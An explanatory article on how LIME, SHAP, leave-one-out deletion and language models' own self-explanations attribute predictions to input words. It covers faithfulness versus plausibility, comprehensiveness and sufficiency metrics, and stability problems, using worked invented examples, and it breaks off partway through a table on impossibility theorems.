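# LIME and SHAP explanations for language models, and the limits of asking a model to explain itself

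## What a local explanation is and how it can be checked

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output for one particular input. It does not describe how the model behaves in general, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) uses the film review "The movie was boring but visually ok" as an example. A model labels it negative, and someone deciding whether to rely on that label wants to know why.

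There are two ways to find out without examining the model's internals. One is to delete words from the review, run the model on what is left, and see whether the label changes. The other is to ask the model to explain the label.

Deletion is easiest to follow with a classifier, a model that picks one label from a fixed list and gives each label a probability. Suppose the class probability of "negative" is 0.90 (all the numbers for this review are invented). Deleting "boring" lowers it to 0.35, deleting "visually" lowers it to 0.88, and deleting "ok" raises it to 0.94, because the review has lost its only positive word. The differences, 0.55, 0.02 and −0.04, are attributions, which are scores for how much each part of the input moved the output. Each changed copy of the review is a perturbation. Deleting one word at a time is called leave-one-out, though Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023),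 in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, call it occlusion. A seven-word review requires seven extra runs of the model.

Leave-one-out can underrate words that have similar effects on the prediction. In "a dull and boring movie", deleting either adjective leaves the other in place, so both may score close to zero even though together they determine the label. LIME fits a simple linear model to many perturbations, and SHAP averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. Both methods address this problem by removing several words at once, which takes more runs.

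### Asking the model

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so what the model has already written becomes part of the input for what it writes next. The text the user supplies at the start is called the prompt.

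A language model can also be used as a classifier. Jurafsky and Martin place a sentence in a prompt that ends just where the word "positive" or "negative" should follow, and compare the probabilities of those two tokens. If they were 0.02 and 0.18, dividing each by their sum would give class probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90. One could then delete words from the sentence and track how these probabilities change. Some companies do not show outsiders their models' token probabilities. Outsiders then have only the label, or a confidence figure that the model generates like any other text.

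A chat works the same way, though the interface hides it. As Huang and colleagues describe the practice in open chat models, the software joins all the earlier messages into one long text, marks each with the role of its sender, and has the model continue from there. So when the user types "why?", the input consists of the request to classify, the review, the word "negative" and the new question. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes this down compactly, with *x* for the input, *ŷ* for the answer and *z* for the explanation:

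*ŷ* ~ p(*ŷ* | *x*), then *z* ~ p(*z* | *x*, *ŷ*)

The sign ~ means "drawn from" and the bar means "given". The answer depends on the review, and the explanation depends on both. A developer could edit the transcript so that the model's earlier reply reads "positive", and then ask "why?". The model would still write a continuation, even though it never gave that answer. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes producing the explanation as "simply another execution of the language model".

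The mechanics establish only that the reply is a second output, with the first one among its inputs. The reply may still be right, because the same model is processing the same review again, and whatever gave "boring" its weight the first time may do so the second time. Sarkar goes further and argues that a model has no access to the process behind its own answer, but that claim needs separate evidence.

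Other parts of the conversation can also influence a model's explanation of itself. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024), the experimenters first had a model classify a text. They then asked it for the words that had mattered most and, in a separate chat, for a minimally changed text that would have received a different label, so that neither reply could influence the other.

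Many newer models generate hidden reasoning before the visible answer. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's developer documentation for GPT-5.5, illustrates a multi-step conversation in which the software carries the visible messages forward and discards the reasoning. If the user then asked "why?", the model would no longer have the reasoning that preceded its answer. Developers can often change this. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, its Claude models can build on reasoning from earlier turns when the developer's code sends it back. Users of a finished product usually can't tell whether the model still has its earlier reasoning.

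### Explaining before the answer or after it

Asking "why?" after the fact is the answer-first order, which researchers call predict-then-explain. The alternative is to instruct the model to set out its reasons and only then give a label. In Sun's notation the dependence turns round:

*z* ~ p(*z* | *x*), then *ŷ* ~ p(*ŷ* | *x*, *z*)

Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps on the way to an answer, has this form.

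If a model generates the label before the explanation, the text of the explanation cannot influence the label. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022) limits this claim to greedy generation, in which the software always takes the most probable next token. Some other schemes compare whole continuations before choosing one, so later words can affect which label is chosen. When a single prompt requests both the label and the reasons, the explanation still comes too late to affect the label, but Sarkar points out that the request for it can, because it is in the input from the start.

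When a model writes its explanation before its answer, the answer depends partly on the explanation's text. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reports that moving the explanation can significantly alter the prediction. Someone who switches to explain-first prompting to understand a label may therefore get an explanation of a different label.

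*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the written reasoning, so only text produced before the answer can have it. Explanatory faithfulness means that the text correctly describes how the model reached its decision, so an explanation written after the answer could also be an honest account. Writing the reasoning first does not guarantee causal faithfulness, because a model may write three sentences of reasons and then give the label it would have given without them.

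### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most of the literature uses "faithfulness", without an adjective, to mean the second of those properties. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

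Siegel and colleagues give an example of explanations that are plausible but not faithful. They showed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available language model, a short description of an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building. The model had to decide whether the statement "An older man is outdoors" followed from the description, contradicted it, or was left open. It chose "left open" with a probability of 99.8% and explained that the man might be sweeping inside a building. The researchers then changed "building" to "greyish building" in the description and ran the task again from scratch. This time the model answered that the statement followed from the description, with a probability of 93.8%, and explained that sweeping the ground implies that the man is outdoors.

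Most readers would accept that second explanation, even though the sweeping cannot account for the change, because the man was sweeping the ground in both versions. The explanation never mentions the word that does account for it. "Because the building is greyish" would have sounded absurd but been much closer to the truth. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model can give a wrong answer and a faithful account of how it got there, which is very useful to anyone looking for errors.

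Confusing the two properties is most harmful when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They also warn against evaluating explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights, which look more sensible, and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected how the model worked.

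### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

If human approval cannot establish that an explanation is faithful, the alternative is to test it by intervening on the model's input. The two most common measures come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of datasets for testing explanations. Both treat an explanation as a set of words *r* from the input *x*, and *m*(*x*) denotes the probability that the model gives to the label it originally chose.

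comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)

sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

For the film review, let the explanation be the single word "boring". The full review gets 0.90 for "negative" and the review without "boring" gets 0.35, so comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. Suppose the model gives 0.86 when its whole input is the word "boring". Sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. High comprehensiveness is good, since the prediction suffered when the word went. Low sufficiency is good, confusingly given the name, since the word by itself nearly reproduced the prediction. Two worse explanations of the same label show the contrast:

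| Word given as the explanation | P(negative) without it | Comprehensiveness | P(negative) from it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "boring" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| "visually" | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| "ok" | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The negative value for "ok" means that the model became more confident once the supposed reason was gone.

Many methods score every word instead of selecting a set of words. DeYoung and colleagues turn these scores into sets by taking the highest-scoring words. In one version, they take as many words as human annotators typically marked. In another, they take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50%, and average the results. These averages mean little without a baseline. On film reviews, ranking the words at random gave one of their models a comprehensiveness of 0.058, so the 0.187 for LIME's ranking looks respectable by comparison.

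Both measures have weaknesses, and language models make some of them worse. Deleting words leaves broken text that may be unlike most of the model's training data, so part of any drop may come from the breakage. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify such fragments until they told it to do its best regardless. A model can also fall back on what it learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to models that still predict a sentiment after every sentiment-bearing word has been removed, and they conclude that deletion tests are a poor fit for language models. They also offer another interpretation, that if the label stays the same when the words named by an explanation are removed, the explanation was wrong about those words.

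Tests that delete words are also somewhat circular, because they favor methods that find important words by deleting them. In the table, the comprehensiveness of "boring" equals its leave-one-out score because both are the same subtraction. A model that writes a list of important words does not have this advantage.

### The missing answer key

These measures are indirect because there is normally no known correct explanation to compare with. Outsiders can see only the input and output text of a closed commercial model. They can read every number in an open model's computation, but there are billions of them, and picking out the ones that matter takes another method of explanation, which would itself need checking. People can't write the correct explanations by hand either because, as Jacovi and Goldberg note, anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation.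 Experimenters can partly solve this by planting a cause themselves, as with "greyish", but they then know only one thing that affected the output, not everything that did.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. An explanation is simpler than the computation it describes, so a critic who looks long enough will find an input on which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is on a given task or kind of input, and whether that is faithful enough for the intended use.

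An explanation from LIME, SHAP or the model itself can be checked by changing the input where the explanation points and measuring how often the output changes as the explanation implies. With long inputs and generated text, deleting parts of the input and rerunning the model takes a lot of computation, while asking the model to explain itself still takes little. It therefore matters a good deal whether the model's own explanation can stand in for the measurement.

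## LIME and the newsgroup classifier

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Its main example is a classifier that distinguishes posts in a newsgroup about Christianity from posts in one about atheism. Newsgroups were discussion boards on the early internet, and researchers often test text classifiers on a collection of about 20,000 posts from twenty of them. This classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model, and it considered only which words a post contained, not their order. It correctly classified 94% of the posts it was tested on, none of which had been used to train it.

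When the researchers ran LIME on one of its predictions, the words in the explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. The word comes from the NNTP-Posting-Host header line. According to *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the frequency of such headers distinguishes almost every group in the collection. Removing the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the classifier then relies on the names of frequent posters.

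The accuracy figure could not show any of this, because the held-out posts came from the same newsgroups and had the same headers. *LIME*, an introductory post from April 2016, repeats the exercise with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The forest's accuracy was 92.4%, and the word "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of the test posts but only twice in the Christianity group. *LIME* also tests one explanation by deleting words from a message. The forest gave the message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and LIME's weights for "Host" and "NNTP" were 0.14 and 0.12. Removing both words lowered the probability to about 0.31, as the weights predicted.

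### From deleted words to weights

LIME first rewrites the text as a list of ones and zeros, one for each distinct word, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. "The movie was boring but visually ok" becomes seven ones. The model may represent words differently internally, but the explanation covers only which words are present.

LIME then creates perturbations by changing some of the ones to zeros. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), the released software picks a random number of words to remove, from one to all of them, and then picks that many words at random. Removing a word removes every occurrence of it. The software creates 5,000 perturbations by default. The seven-word review has only 127 possible perturbations, but a post with 30 distinct words has more than a billion, so LIME samples only a tiny fraction of them.

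The model runs on every perturbation and returns the probability of the label in question. LIME gives more weight to perturbations that are closer to the original, using a function called a kernel:

πₓ(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

Here *x* is the original text, *z* is a perturbation, and *D* is the distance between them. For text, *D* is cosine distance, which is based on the angle between two lists of numbers. The weight is 1 at distance zero, and the width *σ* sets how quickly it falls as the distance grows. The software divides by 2*σ*² instead and sets *σ* to 0.25. With those settings, a copy of the review missing one word gets a weight of 0.96, a copy missing four words gets 0.39, and a copy missing six gets 0.05.

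Finally, LIME fits a surrogate model *g*, which predicts the model's output by adding up one coefficient for each word that is present. Most readers could not take in a coefficient for every word of a long post, so the user sets a limit, *K*. To choose the *K* words, LIME uses Lasso, a form of regression with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. It then fits the coefficients of the chosen words again by weighted least squares, and these are the attributions. (The software's default for this last fit is ridge regression, which adds a mild penalty on large coefficients.)

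The paper states the whole procedure as one objective:

*ξ*(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) + Ω(*g*) ]

*L*(*f*, *g*, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))²

The explanation *ξ*(*x*) is the surrogate that minimizes the expression in brackets. *G* is the set of candidate surrogates, here linear models, *f* is the model being explained, and *z′* is the list of ones and zeros for the perturbation *z*. *L* adds up the squared gaps between the model's output and the surrogate's, each multiplied by its kernel weight. Ω, the complexity penalty, is zero if the surrogate uses at most *K* words and infinite if it uses more. Finding the best *K* words exactly would take too long, so LIME uses Lasso as a shortcut.

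Suppose a classifier given "a dull and boring movie" again assigns "negative" a probability of 0.9 if at least one of the adjectives is present and 0.2 if neither is. Leave-one-out scores both adjectives at zero. If LIME weighted the four combinations of the two words equally, the best linear fit would give each adjective a coefficient of 0.35.

### Tests on simple models and on people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the words a model uses by applying it to models they could read. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs, and restricted each model to at most ten words for any one review. With 15,000 perturbations and up to ten words per explanation, LIME found more than 90% of the words used, for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler method, which removed the most influential words one after another, did much worse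 on the decision trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

This was a fairly easy test because LIME could name as many words as the models could use. Recall also doesn't measure whether the weights are right. Mardaoui and Garreau later proved that they are for some simple models. If a model only checks whether one particular word is present, LIME with enough samples gives that word a weight of one and every other word zero. For a small decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food", or contains both "about" and "everything", LIME gives those three words large weights and the rest almost nothing. The results of 100 runs on a Yelp review matched the theory. These are also simple models, though, and a proof about a three-word tree is weak evidence about a neural network.

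The other experiments tested whether explanations help people. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a second newsgroup classifier after removing many of the words that would be useless elsewhere, such as those from headers. They then tried both classifiers on new web pages about Christianity and atheism, 819 of each:

| Classifier | Accuracy on the original test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
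| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Guessing would get 50% on the web pages, so the classifier that scored higher on the original test barely beat that. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw the two classifiers' explanations side by side, for at most six posts with six words each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 participants.

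Most workers chose correctly, and they did better with LIME than with the simpler word-removal method. They also did better when an algorithm picked posts whose explanations covered many different important words than when posts were chosen at random. But even the simpler method worked well, so part of the benefit came from seeing any reasonable list of influential words. The task also suited the workers' knowledge, since anyone can see that "Posting" is a bad reason to call a text atheist. They might have missed a word that sounded religious but was just as useless outside the newsgroups.

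In a follow-up, workers marked words they thought the worse classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. Ten people each started a separate line of classifiers. After three rounds, the researchers had 250 classifiers, and accuracy on the web pages had improved. This improvement is better evidence of faithfulness than the workers' earlier choices, because removing words the classifier had ignored should have changed little. Comparing it with the effect of removing random words would have made the evidence stronger.

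In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. They used 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course. Eight of the predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

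| | Before seeing explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a likely feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

LIME's explanations highlighted the parts of each picture that had pushed the classifier toward its answer. The researchers knew the cause because they had planted it, and the explanations led nearly all the students to it. The researchers acknowledge that the sample was small. The students also answered the same questions about the same pictures twice, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look.

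### The assumptions behind the design

LIME treats the model as a function that returns one number. With more than two classes, it explains the probability of each class separately. A label without a probability is less informative, because most small changes to the input don't change the label. Generated text isn't a number, so LIME can't explain it directly.

LIME also needs fast queries. On a laptop in 2016, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 samples took under 3 seconds. Explaining one from Inception, Google's neural network for images, took about 10 minutes. A language model that needed one second per query would take 83 minutes to answer 5,000 queries one at a time. Some of that time is wasted, because many samples may contain no information about the model's behavior near the original input, as *Green LIME* (2025) points out.

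The explanation also has to be short. Ribeiro and colleagues observe that nobody can understand a prediction from hundreds or thousands of contributing features, even with a weight for each. Their own explanations had six or ten words. That is enough if a few words decide the outcome, but a model can also rely a little on each of many words in a long document.

Deleting words caused no problems for the newsgroup classifier, which ignored word order and grammar, but it can for models that read sentences. *LIME-LLM* (2026) argues that the "broken" text produced by random deletion makes attributions unstable and misleading, so it has a language model fill the gaps with fluent text.

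LIME assumes that the model behaves almost linearly close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is highly non-linear even there, "there may not be a faithful explanation" among linear ones. The "dull and boring" classifier is a small example. The surrogate that gives each adjective 0.35 predicts an impossible probability of 1.075 for the full text, and 0.375 when both adjectives are gone, where the classifier gives 0.2. No pair of coefficients can express the classifier's rule that either adjective is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the perturbations and showing users the result. Users can then see when a poor fit makes the weights unreliable, though they still won't have a better explanation.

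Sometimes the parts LIME divides an input into can't explain the prediction. The paper gives the example of a model that calls every sepia-toned photograph "retro". Graying out patches of the picture can't explain that prediction, because the tone is in all of them.

### Different explanations from the same input

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so two runs on the same post and classifier can produce different words. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters on the newsgroup data. They trained another type of classifier, which reached 91% accuracy, on the Christianity and atheism posts and ran LIME 100 times on each post they examined. The six words LIME chose varied between runs, and many of the frequently chosen ones were uninformative.

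The results were steadier for a classifier that separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. On one post, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" in every run. The researchers count all three as relevant to the subject, but Netcom was an internet provider and "sternlight" looks like a surname, so those two may be clues of the same kind as "Posting". An explanation can be stable even when the classifier relies on poor clues. On another post, the chosen words were mostly uninformative. Zhang and colleagues treat such differences between documents as a source of uncertainty, but the differences might also accurately reflect the classifier, since it can rely on sensible words in one post and irrelevant ones in the next.

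LIME's explanations also depend on its settings, above all how far the perturbations stray from the original and how much the distant ones count. Zhang and colleagues built artificial data with eight features. Three of the features determined which of six regions a data point fell into, and each region had its own set of features that decided the label. LIME often named the features that defined the regions instead of those that decided the label within a region. In one region, sampling ten times closer to the data point recovered the right features. With text, Mardaoui and Garreau found that the word "came" in one document had a negative weight at a narrow kernel width and a positive weight at a wider one. They know of no principled way to choose the width.

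Ribeiro and colleagues had expected the kernel to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that with images it makes LIME sensitive to that noise. LIME divides an image into regions and grays out a random selection of them. With 20 regions and the default width for images, a sample that lacks half the regions has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and even a sample that lacks only one has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. Only about one sample in 50,000 keeps at least 19 regions. Almost all the samples therefore have negligible weight, and the penalty on large coefficients dominates the fit and pushes the attributions toward zero. The small attributions that remain depend heavily on the random draw. In one example, two runs with 16,384 samples each produced lists of features with a Jaccard index below 0.4, which means that fewer than 40% of all the features listed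 appeared in both lists. Tan and colleagues instead draw samples close to the original, so that all of them can be weighted equally. This gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples.

The text version of LIME should suffer less from this problem. Its default kernel leaves useful weight on samples with many deletions, as the figures for the film review show, and Mardaoui and Garreau argue that the penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words. They also prove that LIME's weights converge as the number of samples grows. But the number of samples their proof requires rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 512. LIME may often need far fewer samples than this worst-case figure, but the proof offers little assurance for long documents. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026), which applied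 LIME to logged sequences of events, provides some direct evidence that stability falls as inputs get longer. It reports a correlation between length and stability of −0.66 for a neural network and a much weaker −0.16 for a model built from decision trees.

Estimates of LIME's instability vary widely. In *ITL-LIME* (2025), the features that LIME selected in repeated runs had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 in one setting and 0.87 in another. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) ran LIME ten times on each of 100 images and found good agreement on the ten most important regions, 0.889 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' result for images, though the two studies used different measures and may have used different settings. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) ran several methods 50 times per data point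 on tabular data. Features near the top of a ranking were generally easier to tell apart than those lower down, and SHAP was usually more stable than LIME. A reader of a single LIME explanation therefore has more reason to trust the first word or two than the order of the fifth and sixth.

Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the software's random draws, makes LIME return the same answer every time by repeating one sample. This hides the uncertainty without reducing it. Using more samples does reduce it, and running LIME several times shows how much remains. Both remedies require more queries. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, notes this conflict between stability and efficiency. Ten runs at the default setting take 50,000 queries to explain one prediction, which is practical with a random forest but rarely with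 a large language model.

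## SHAP on a two-word review, and what its scores cannot prove

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods produce the same kind of explanation. Each gives a starting value and one score per part of the input, and these add up to approximately the model's output. Lundberg and Lee argued that only one way of setting the scores has three desirable properties, and called the resulting framework SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations).

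The scores are Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A player's share is how much the winnings grow when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the team could assemble. SHAP treats the parts of the input as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

The two-word review "not bad" is enough to show how this works. Suppose a classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 for the whole review, 0.40 for "not" alone, 0.10 for "bad" alone and 0.50 for an empty text (these numbers are invented). The words can arrive in two orders:

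| Order | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "bad" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "bad" | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 | 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30 |
| "bad", then "not" | 0.70 − 0.10 = +0.60 | 0.10 − 0.50 = −0.40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | +0.25 | −0.05 |

For a text of *M* words, the general formula for the Shapley value of word *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

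The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, including the empty set. |*S*| is the number of words in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only those words are present. The first bracket is the share of all word orders in which exactly the words in *S* come before word *i*. The second is the change in output when word *i* is added to *S*. With two words, both shares are 1/2. With three, the share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/3 for the pair of other words, and 1/6 for each of those words alone.

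Calculating SHAP scores exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the words. The two-word review has four subsets, but a 20-word review has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, and each further word doubles the number. At one second per query, the calculation for 20 words would take about 12 days. In practice, SHAP software samples the subsets or uses a shortcut that suits one type of model.

### Why "bad" changes sign

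Leave-one-out and LIME give different scores for the same review. Suppose LIME's kernel gives the full text a weight of 1, each single word 0.5 and the empty text 0.1.

| Method | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| LIME | +0.46 | +0.16 |
| Shapley values | +0.25 | −0.05 |

Leave-one-out gives "bad" a positive score because deleting it from "not bad" lowers the probability by 0.30. The Shapley value averages that 0.30 contribution with the effect of adding "bad" to an empty text, which lowers the probability by 0.40, so the result is slightly negative.

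LIME's scores fall between the leave-one-out scores and the Shapley values because its kernel gives the empty text a little weight. If that weight were zero, LIME would fit the other three texts exactly and give the leave-one-out scores. It would give the Shapley values if all four texts had equal weight, though this doesn't generally hold for longer texts. At a weight of 0.5 for the empty text, LIME's score for "bad" would be zero. The sign of the score therefore depends on a setting, as it did for "came" when Mardaoui and Garreau varied the kernel width.

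The methods measure different things, so none of these numbers is a mistake. Leave-one-out measures how deleting the word from this review changes the model's output. LIME's scores describe the best additive rule for texts close to this one. A Shapley value is the average effect of adding the word when the other words may or may not already be present.

A user can easily misread either score for "bad". The SHAP score of −0.05 could be taken to mean that deleting the word would raise the probability of "positive", but deleting it would lower the probability from 0.70 to 0.40. The leave-one-out score of +0.30 could be taken to mean that "bad" is a word of praise to the classifier, but on its own the word lowers the probability to 0.10. No method that gives each word a single score can express the most important fact about this classifier, which is that each word lowers the probability by itself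 but the two together raise it.

### The three properties

Lundberg and Lee based their case for Shapley values on these properties:

- **Local accuracy**: the starting value and the scores add up exactly to the model's output. For "not bad", 0.50 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.70. Adding the leave-one-out scores to 0.50 gives 1.40, which isn't a possible probability, and LIME's surrogate predicts 0.65 for the full review.
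- **Missingness**: a part that is absent from the input gets a score of zero.
- **Consistency**: if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before, whatever other parts are present, its score must not fall. Suppose a retrained classifier gives "not bad" 0.80 and everything else stays the same. Neither word's score may then go down, and the Shapley values do rise, to +0.30 and 0.00.

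Their uniqueness theorem, which states that only Shapley values give an additive explanation with all three properties, isn't quite right. In *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, van Batenburg (2025) found a rule that has all three properties but differs from the Shapley values. The rule adds the parts in one fixed order and scores each by the change it causes. If "not" always comes first, the scores are −0.10 and +0.30, which also add up to the required 0.20.

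The missing requirement is symmetry, which means that two parts with the same effect in every combination must get the same score. Van Batenburg's counterexample has two features, each worth 1 alone and worth 3 together. The fixed-order rule gives one feature 2 and the other 1, while the Shapley value is 1.5 for both. Van Batenburg thus shows that symmetry doesn't follow from consistency, contrary to what Lundberg and Lee had argued. The thesis also corrects the formula printed in the theorem and proves the corrected version in full.

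The repair does little harm to SHAP in most uses, since few people would want to treat interchangeable features differently. Text is a less clear case, because words come in an order and a left-to-right rule is not absurd. The theorem shows that anyone who wants these properties must use Shapley values, but it gives no reason to think that scores with these properties answer the user's question. Lundberg and Lee also reported user studies in which SHAP agreed with human intuition better than earlier methods did, but this is evidence that its explanations are plausible, not that they are faithful to the model.

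### Shapley values from a regression

LIME's scores come from a weighted regression, and Lundberg and Lee proved that the same kind of regression can produce Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, drops LIME's complexity penalty and replaces its kernel with this one:

π(*z*) = (*M* − 1) / [ C(*M*, |*z*|) · |*z*| · (*M* − |*z*|) ]

Here |*z*| is the number of words that the perturbation *z* keeps, and C(*M*, |*z*|) is the number of ways to choose that many words from *M*. The denominator is zero for both the empty text and the full text, which makes their weights infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly on both.

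For "not bad", the surrogate must therefore start at 0.50 and end at 0.70, so the two scores must sum to +0.20. Scores of −0.10 and −0.40 would fit the single-word texts perfectly, but they sum to −0.50, which is 0.70 too low. Because the single-word texts have equal weights, adding 0.35 to each score keeps the squared errors smallest. This gives +0.25 and −0.05, the Shapley values.

Kernel SHAP weights nearly empty texts very differently from LIME. In a seven-word review, a copy that keeps one word has the same weight as a copy missing one word, about 0.14, while copies that keep three or four words have a tenth of that. LIME's default weights were 0.05 for the copy that keeps one word and 0.96 for the copy missing one. Kernel SHAP thus depends heavily on the model's output for texts of one or two words, which are the least like the texts people would ask a language model to classify.

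For longer inputs, Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the subsets, so its scores vary between runs, as LIME's do. Lundberg and Lee found that it reached similar accuracy with fewer queries than an older method that samples separately for each feature. Some shortcuts avoid sampling. In a linear model with independent features, for example, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between its value and its average.

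### What a "missing" feature is

The formula needs the model's output when some features are missing, and most models can't run with gaps in their input. A model that predicts loan defaults from income, age and debt needs a number for each. Lundberg and Lee define the output for a set of known features as the model's average output over all the inputs that share them:

*v*(*S*) = E[ *f*(*z*) | *z*_S ]

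Calculating this properly requires knowing which values of the missing features tend to occur with the known ones. Lundberg and Lee offer two simplifying assumptions. If the features are independent of one another, the software can fill the gaps with values drawn from the data, without regard to the known features. If the model is also linear, the software can fill each gap with the feature's average value and run the model once.

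Under SHAP's definition, the value for "not bad" without "not" would be the model's average output over the words people write before "bad", such as "very", "so" and sometimes "not". If words are assumed to be independent, any word from any review could fill the gap, which gives texts such as "director bad". The invented example deletes the word. Suppose that filling the gap with likely words gives 0.25 where deletion gave 0.10, and the other three values stay the same. The Shapley value of "bad" then changes from −0.05 to +0.025, so its sign depends on how "not" is removed.

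The uniqueness theorem doesn't help with this choice, since it applies only after the choice has been made. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say this choice is often the most consequential modeling decision in Shapley-based attribution. They note that the conditional average and the version that assumes independence generally give different Shapley values unless the features are independent, and words in a sentence rarely are.

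Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show how large the difference can be. They trained a linear model to predict whether people would die within five years, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. Body mass index got a score of zero under the independence assumption, but a nonzero score with the conditional average, because it is correlated with features the model used. A user could see the nonzero score as an error, or as a useful warning that the model relies indirectly on something its developers left out.

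### Identical scores, opposite behavior

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that users cannot infer some facts about a model's behavior from SHAP scores any better than by guessing at random, even when the software computes every score exactly. The result holds for any method that, like SHAP, is complete and linear, applied to models as flexible as neural networks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over a set of comparison inputs. Completeness is local accuracy with that average as the starting value. A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of simpler models, the model's scores are the sums of the simpler models' scores.

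The proof constructs models with the same scores and different behavior. Suppose two lenders each estimate an applicant's chance of approval from income alone, and the comparison inputs are three equally common incomes (again, the numbers are invented):

| Income | Lender A's model | Lender B's model |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
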